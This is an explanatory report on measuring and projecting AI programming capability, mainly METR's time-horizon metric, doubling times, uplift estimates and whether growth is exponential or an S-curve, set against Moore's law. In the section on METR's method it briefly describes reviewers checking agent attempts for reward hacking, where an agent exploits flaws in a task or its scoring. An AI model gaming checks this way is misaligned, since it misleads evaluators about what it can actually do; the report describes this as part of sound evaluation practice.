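# Projecting the growth of AI programming capability, and how it compares with Moore's law

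## What is being projected, and the arithmetic of repeated gains

AI programming capability is the ability of artificial intelligence systems to write, test and repair computer programs. When ChatGPT was released in 2022, it could do coding tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By March 2026, the best AI agents, which are models that work through a task step by step and run code as they go, could do tasks that take a person more than fourteen hours. Both figures come from AI Digest's online explainer *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Fourie's *What is Funny about Moore's Law?* gives its duration as almost five decades.

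People who apply Moore's law to AI expect yearly gains to compound. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "programming capability". It can mean what an AI does alone, how much faster a person works with it, or how much useful software is produced. A growth rate for one of these does not apply to the others.

### Three quantities under one name

Researchers have measured solo performance most closely. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which expresses this performance as a time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works, and agents typically finish several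 times faster than people. The measure is becoming somewhat harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A person's gain in speed is a different quantity, usually called uplift. It is the factor by which a person or team gets more done with AI than without it. Uplift is a multiplier, meaning the ratio of a quantity after a change to its value before. Software output is different from uplift because it also depends on how much of the extra work ends up in programs that somebody uses.

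METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its own measure, argues that a doubled time horizon does not imply doubled uplift. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour. Some tasks are worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, whereas the headline time horizon is based on a 50% success rate. To convert a time horizon into a speed-up, a researcher would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, for each length of task and each level of AI capability. Measuring this requires screen recordings or detailed usage logs, which a benchmark does not provide.

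There is a similar gap between the tasks people give to AI and the whole working day. In February 2026 METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Time savings on those tasks were roughly 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity. One reason is that the tasks fill only part of the day. Suppose a researcher codes for four hours with a fourfold saving and spends the other four hours in meetings. The day now holds 16 hours' worth of coding and four of meetings, or 20 hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5. That figure overstates the gain if the researcher took on some of the coding only because the tool made it quick. The researcher's old day, with four hours of coding and four of meetings, would take five hours with the tool instead of eight, a factor of 1.6.

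Which of those factors is right depends on the question being asked, as METR (2026) shows in a May note on how people change their tasks. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time per pull request but doesn't change the time per document. The engineer keeps the same split of hours and produces four documents and eight pull requests.

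The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 1.33. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, so uplift on new tasks is 1.5. The gain in value lies between these two figures, at a point that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. METR tries a formula in which value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives 1.41 here. METR also works through a case in which pull requests become five times faster. The table below adds a more extreme case, in which the engineer's speed at pull requests doubles every year for ten years.

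| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 1,024 times (ten yearly doublings) | 2.0 | 32 | 512 |

An exponential trend in one kind of work therefore produces a gain on old tasks that levels off at twofold, a gain in value that grows 41% a year, and a count of hours replaced that nearly doubles every year by the end. The 32-fold gain in value depends heavily on the assumed formula, and it falls towards twofold if extra pull requests are a poor substitute for documents. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick. The more of these a programmer takes on, the more the hours replaced exceed the gain in value.

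### Doubling times and annual factors

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal period, and it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If *d* is the doubling time in months, then

annual factor = 2^(12/*d*)

Moore's law, with a doubling time of 24 months, gives growth by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, a year. A doubling time of 7 months gives a factor of 3.3 a year, and one of 4 months gives 8. AI Digest quotes a doubling time for the time horizon of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 4 months for 2024 and 2025.

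| Doubling time | Factor after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 10 | 102 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 380 | about 145,000 |
| 4 months | 8 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, the effect of a small error in it grows with the length of the projection. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon estimates in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, or about 6.4 months, which METR rounds to 7. Using the unrounded figure raises the annual growth factor from 3.3 to 3.6. This hardly matters for next year's forecast, but over ten years it makes the total growth almost three times larger.

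AI Digest extrapolates the 7-month doubling trend to tasks of one working day in 2027, one working week in 2028 and one working month in 2029. Each step from one length to the next is a four- or fivefold increase, which takes 14 to 16 months at that rate. But according to AI Digest, agents had already passed fourteen hours by March 2026, so they reached the working-day step earlier than projected.

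Growth is superexponential when its doubling time gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite after ten years. No real quantity does that, so the pattern must break before then. Still, there is an argument for expecting the time horizon to grow this way for a while. An AI that could do any human task would have an infinite time horizon, so the doubling time has to shorten at some point on the way there. METR thinks the argument is good but warns that there is little data on how quickly it would shorten. In one forecasting model, changing the setting that controls this can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

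An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles yearly in its early phase, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it reaches 31, compared with 32 under pure exponential growth. After ten years it reaches 506, compared with 1,024, and after fifteen years 970, compared with 32,768. With real, noisy data, nobody could tell the two curves apart from the first five years alone. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons, because when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in them produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, nobody can rule out a ceiling.

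### Ten years of Moore's law in 20 minutes

In November 2024 Matt Webb, who writes the blog Interconnected, expressed an AI speed-up in terms of Moore's law. A job that had taken four days now took 20 minutes, which Webb called "equivalent to computers getting 10 years better overnight". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted the remark. Conffab's *Happy birthday to the BBC In Our Time podcast* (2024) traces it to Webb's post marking twenty years of a BBC radio programme's podcast.

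The job is almost certainly one Webb described in a post of 7 February 2023, a date that Interconnected's *32 posts tagged gpt-3* confirms. To make the programme's archive easy to browse, Webb needed to extract guests, synopses and reading lists from roughly a thousand inconsistently written web pages. Writing the usual fiddly code to handle every format would have taken days. Webb instead spent 20 minutes connecting the pages to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and left it running overnight for about $30.

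Four 8-hour days are 1,920 minutes, and 1,920 divided by 20 is a factor of 96. Since 2^6.6 is about 96, the job sped up by 6.6 doublings. At 24 months a doubling, that is 13.2 years of Moore's law. At 18 months it is 9.9 years, so Webb's "10 years" rests on the faster version of the law, a version still in common use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, setting "2x every 18 months" against a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI. (That price is yet another quantity. A model that costs a tenth as much does not thereby write ten times as much useful software.)

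Errors in the inputs change the answer fairly little, because it is a logarithm. If the job would really have taken two days, the factor halves to 48, but the answer falls by only one doubling, or 18 months. The answer depends much more on what counts as the job. The 20 minutes covers the extraction code, but not the overnight run or the rest of the website. If, for illustration, the rest took two more ordinary working days, the whole project would have shrunk from 48 hours to a little over 16. That is about a threefold gain, or 2.3 years of Moore's law at the 18-month rate.

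A larger problem is that the comparison doesn't support a forecast. It takes the ratio between how long two methods took to do one job, and works out how long chip-makers would have needed to achieve the same ratio. It doesn't include how fast AI was improving, so it can't predict the size or date of the next jump. Repeating the gain would mean cutting the job from 20 minutes to 12.5 seconds, and repeating it again would mean cutting it to about an eighth of a second. Estimating a growth rate requires at least two dated jumps, measured in the same way on comparable work, and Webb's story has only one.

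### One jump, or a jump every year

If two software teams both double their speed this year, their records will be identical at the end of it. Suppose one team then stays at its new speed while the other doubles again every year. Ten years from the start, the first will still be twice as fast as it was originally, and the second will be 1,024 times as fast. The first team has had a one-off rise in level, while the second has had sustained growth.

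Most of the striking accounts of AI-assisted programming describe that first year. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), which asked developers what AI had let them do, drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finished it in two days, including review, instead of two weeks. In *Jas* (2026), a developer built five parallel versions of a graphics program in an estimated 120 to 160 evening hours, compared with one to two years of full-time work for a single version by conventional means. The developer estimates that AI increased what one person can take on by a factor of ten, or possibly a hundred, but adds that the ratio "is not a measurement". Taken at face value, that increase equals five to ten years of Moore's law, assuming a doubling every 18 months. But it still compares working with AI to working without it.

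Measuring growth requires asking the same question at more than one date. METR (2026) came close to this by asking 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work in March of three different years. The median answers were 1.3 for 2025, looking back, 2 for 2026, and 2.5 as a forecast for 2027. The reported multiplier therefore rose by 54% in one year, and respondents expected it to rise a further 25% in the next. These figures are impressions, the first based on memory and the last a guess, but they imply growth well short of a yearly doubling. The same respondents put their current gain in speed at a median of threefold.

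A company's productivity gain from AI can differ widely from the speed-up in its models' progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) covers a METR investigation in which Anthropic staff using the firm's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, the firm's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace on a combined benchmark scale. The first figure compares work with and without AI and the second compares two rates of progress, so neither is an annual growth factor for software. However, the staff's self-rating had doubled within a few months, and a claim of sustained growth needs repeated observations of this kind.

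For the second team to keep doubling, three things would have to happen every year. First, AI would have to improve by the same proportion, even though each doubling is a larger absolute step than all the earlier ones put together. Second, the gains would have to reach parts of the job that earlier gains had missed, because those parts soon take up most of the time. After ten doublings, a task that once filled an eight-hour day would take 28 seconds. No person can state what is wanted, read the result and decide whether to trust it that quickly, so AI would have to take over most of that work too, or people would have to stop doing it. Third, the team would need enough work worth doing. At 1,024 times its old speed, it would finish what used to be a 2,000-hour working year in about two hours, and its output would be worth 1,024 times as much only if people also wanted what it made in the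 remaining 1,998 hours.

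## The benchmark trend: how long a programming task AI can complete

Calculating a growth rate requires repeated, comparable measurements, which few AI tests have provided because each covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models soon score close to full marks, and researchers replace the test with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* presents METR's time horizon as a way around this problem. The time horizon uses human working time as its scale, which covers both one-second steps and day-long projects. This lets METR put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as the agents of 2026.

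### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, currently the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps of a developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Longer ones come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours. Every task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, nearly always one that a program can check.

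METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed while testing the task.

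METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, where the agent exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of solving the problem. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

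Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a human expert, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is a number for how steeply success falls off, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from 10-minute to 20-minute tasks reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5-hour to 10-hour tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. (The curve describes how one model's success falls as tasks get longer. It has no bearing on whether growth over the years will level off in an S-curve.)

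For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 67% for a one-hour task, 33% for a four-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The agent therefore fails at some tasks much shorter than its horizon and completes some much longer ones, so the horizon is not the longest task it can complete.

### What a two-hour horizon means

These percentages are averages over many tasks, and an agent's chances on a particular task are often much closer to 0 or 100%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the 2025 suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So when an agent fails at a two-hour task, running it again often won't help.

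The humans in the comparison are METR's contractors, who know their field but have never seen the code before, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than established team members. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of how people use METR's chart, that the gap may be as much as tenfold. With a tenfold gap, a two-hour horizon would cover only 12 minutes of an experienced colleague's work.

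METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Research* list summarises an August 2025 comparison in which code that scored well was often not ready to use because of poor test coverage, formatting or overall quality. The horizon also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Across nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, METR found similar growth rates but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

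A long task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

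### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the method. The paper tested models released since 2019 on 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour.

In January 2026 METR replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times under the two suites are below, with METR's 95% intervals where it gave them.

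| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Annual factor, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR didn't rerun any model from before 2023 and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, although the models themselves hadn't changed. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5 11% higher. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had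 no rigid rule for choosing them.

The bottom row is the most exciting and deserves the least weight. It covers about two years of models, and METR gave no interval for it. The choice between 196 and 131 days is harder. The first averages over seven years, including early models that could do almost nothing on the suite, while the second describes the period in which AI agents became useful but depends more on which tasks METR picked. It is reasonable to carry both forward. (Whether the steepening is real, and whether an exponential is the right curve at all, are questions for the next section.)

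The horizons of some leading models show how much ground the trend covers.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
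| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 are from METR's January release. The Opus 4.6 figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and includes a correction METR made in March, so it is not strictly comparable with the rows above. AI Digest's figure of more than fourteen hours for the same month is probably the uncorrected estimate for the same model. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year.

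At 80% reliability the horizons are much shorter, by a factor of about five in the 2025 paper. GPT-5's 80% horizon on the 2025 suite was 25 minutes, compared with a previous best of 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Mythos Preview reached about four hours, according to Naam's reading of METR's chart. That would be almost ten times GPT-5's figure within a year, although the change of suite accounts for some of the increase.

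METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The fitted curve still gives a rough estimate of horizons at high success rates. If Mythos Preview's horizons are 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, β is 1, and the 98% horizon is one forty-ninth of 16 hours, or about 20 minutes. For work that is worth delegating only if the AI almost never fails, the 20-minute figure is a better guide than the 16-hour one.

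*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November to test how far the results depend on METR's choices, mainly its treatment of human task times. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it rests on one or two attempts or on a guess, and leaves out the attempts at which people failed. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the intervals on the horizons by 14%, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

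If every human time were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too, and the slope on a logarithmic scale would stay the same. The slope changes only if the errors grow or shrink with task length. That could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish faster and make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this and has asked METR for it.

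### Why the measure runs out at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the agent usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Even the enlarged suite has only 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

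If the horizon were estimated from only ten tasks of about 16 hours each, with a β of 1, an agent that solved five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours. Solving seven would raise the estimate to 37 hours, and solving nine would raise it to 144 hours. If the agent solved all ten, the estimate would have no upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the intervals on recent models are wide because the models fail too few tasks for the data to rule out very high values. The upper limits in the table are therefore not very informative, and the one for Opus 4.6 is even higher than the one for Mythos Preview, which did better.

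The data on human times for long tasks are also weak, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. The closer a model comes to solving the whole suite, the more the result depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes fixing a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

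The critic Gary Marcus thinks people have made too much of the ceiling. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that Mythos Preview exhausts the suite only if 50% success is enough, and that there is plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He is right about the 80% horizon, which at four hours is well within the suite's range. METR could keep tracking it for about two more doublings, until it reached 16 hours. By then, however, the 80% result would also depend on the hardest tasks, most of which have no measured human time.

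### What METR has used since

One response is to find much longer tasks that a computer can still mark. MirrorCode, a benchmark from which METR published early results in April 2026, has agents rebuild existing software. METR reports that agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. The original program makes it mostly clear what the copy should do. Most new software has no such model, so MirrorCode is evidence about unusually well-defined long tasks.

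MirrorCode does not show that the horizon had already reached weeks. With a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives a 17% chance of success on a task of two working weeks, so the curve predicts some successes at that length even without the advantage of a precise target. Estimating a new horizon would require the success rate over a broad set of such tasks.

In July METR tried a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which doesn't rely on a fixed list of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A 1% gain in speed takes people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

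Six models then each had a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. If spent entirely on labour, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of a person's time, close to the 16 hours from the other method. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since the result comes from one project and METR regards its estimate of human costs as very uncertain.

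Companies' internal records provide another check, because they cover tasks that employees wanted done. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

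If we take the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's recent pace, but it started several times lower than the benchmark's. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google's.

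Some of the gap arises because OpenAI's tasks belong to people who know the systems, while METR's timings come from people who do not. But even if people who know the systems work ten times faster, that would not fully explain Naam's figures, which are 33 and 41 times lower than the benchmark trend implies for the same models. The rest presumably reflects messier work with less clearly defined goals. A company's own records are therefore a better starting point than the benchmark trend for deciding how large a job to give an agent there.

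METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment and colleagues that evaluates public models on capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

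Two of the new tasks show this weakness. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects the weakness to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. This has worked very well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where the answer may take months to become clear, or never do so.

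These two results measure judgment at a single date, so they don't show how fast it is improving. It could be improving slowly, or quickly from a low start. The results still limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the time-horizon trend, because programming jobs that last weeks usually include deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

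A working month is about 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour working year. Reaching a 167-hour horizon from a 16-hour one would require a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach a one-month horizon. The table also includes calculations that start from the two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 131 days each | At 196 days each | At Moore's pace of 24 months |
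| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 18 months | 28 months | 8.6 years |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 15 months | 22 months | 6.8 years |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 10 months | 3.2 years |

Counting from METR's May 2026 measurement, the date for the middle row is July 2027 at the faster rate and March 2028 at the slower one, both earlier than AI Digest's projection of 2029. Allowing for uncertainty in the starting point as well, the two METR rates give dates from December 2026 to August 2028. At the pace of Moore's law, the same growth would take until early 2033.

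At the recent rate, uncertainty about AI's time horizon in May affects the forecast more than uncertainty about how fast that horizon is growing. METR's interval for the post-2023 doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a wait of 12 to 18 months from a starting horizon of 16 hours. Varying the starting horizon across its own interval gives a wait of 7 to 18 months. A better set of long tasks would therefore improve this forecast more than another year of results from the existing tasks.

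Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd estimated this indirectly from Anthropic's internal index of model capability, not from running the models on long tasks. If the horizon was 16 hours in May, doubling every 196 days would have brought it to about 34 hours by early December, and doubling every 131 days would have brought it to 49 hours. Todd's estimate is closer to the slower rate, but the starting point and the conversion from the index to hours are far too uncertain to show which rate is right.

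Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% gives later dates. If the 80% horizon was four hours in May, it needs two more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a month. It would get there in 23 months at the faster rate or 35 at the slower, which means roughly spring 2028 to spring 2029.

It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean for a real project. METR notes that most work lasting months requires collaboration, but the tasks in its suite are all self-contained, and none requires the agent to exchange messages with a person over time. METR says it cannot tell from the data whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's feedback for three years, or someone who works entirely alone.

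Checking the month-long projection by the original method would be expensive. Three successful human attempts at each of just ten 167-hour tasks would take about 5,000 hours of skilled work, which would cost METR $750,000 at the $150 an hour it assumed for the speedrun. Each attempt would take a contractor a month, during which the horizon would grow by about 17% at the faster rate.

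## Whether the benchmark curve shows exponential growth

Every projected date for a time horizon of one month of work assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace. The points on METR's chart lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with steady doubling. But other curves also fit these points, including some that level off within months and others that bend upwards.

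### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They took METR's estimates for 15 models that led the field when they came out, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve. In a convenient form, the curve is

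*h* = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *d*₀)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, *C* is the ceiling and *k* is the early growth rate. The date *d*₀ is the inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the month before. METR's original paper put that point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date in Ge and colleagues' fit, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite they used, so their ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on that suite was slightly higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its interval ran from under two hours to more than 20, so it doesn't show whether the model passed the ceiling.

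Later models settled the question by exceeding the paper's ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 to its record on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, and now estimates its time horizon at about 12 hours. It added Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's newer task suite gives higher estimates (55% higher for GPT-5), and adjusting for this would raise the paper's ceiling to about seven hours. The low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is still above that.

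Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit went wrong partly because it minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate that is too high by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Measured in minutes, the S-curve does very well, with a typical error of about five compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But GPT-4's horizon was only 3.5 minutes, so an error of five minutes can hide almost any mistake about the first four years of the trend. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on models released since late 2024.

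Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes from larger models and more data. "Reasoning" applies only to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from base ability were slowing just as gains from reasoning began, and the two together kept the line looking straight.

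Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. The product grows exponentially at first, then by a smaller and smaller factor as successive components level off, and stops growing after the last one does unless new components are added. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming further breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues accept that this could happen, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade.

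The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, then diverge. A horizon that started at GPT-5's level and doubled every seven months would reach about seven hours by that date, or 11 on the newer suite, so the models of spring 2026 were already ahead of both curves. Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement again in November, and there has been no sign of a plateau.

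That is still not a decisive test. The reasoning component is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so it can at most double the horizon after June 2026, and the base component can add a little more. The two-part model therefore has a ceiling of roughly 20 to 25 hours on the newer suite, but METR's tasks can't reliably distinguish a 25-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

Two later models were enough to overturn the June 2025 fit, which supports METR's warning that early data cannot determine the ceiling of an S-curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the newer data. The curves fit past results about equally well, but their projections differed greatly.

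### Faster growth since reasoning models arrived

Testing a curve on data that was not used to fit it is a stricter test than checking how well it matches the data that was. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability. The measures are the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon itself grows exponentially.

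Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and used it to predict the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these best. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

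A pair of straight lines implies that growth in the time horizon switched once from one exponential rate to a faster one, rather than that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Several curves that bend continuously upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling (though one allowed a break to a slower line), so the study does little to test the S-curve hypothesis.

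The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little to show a real change of pace.

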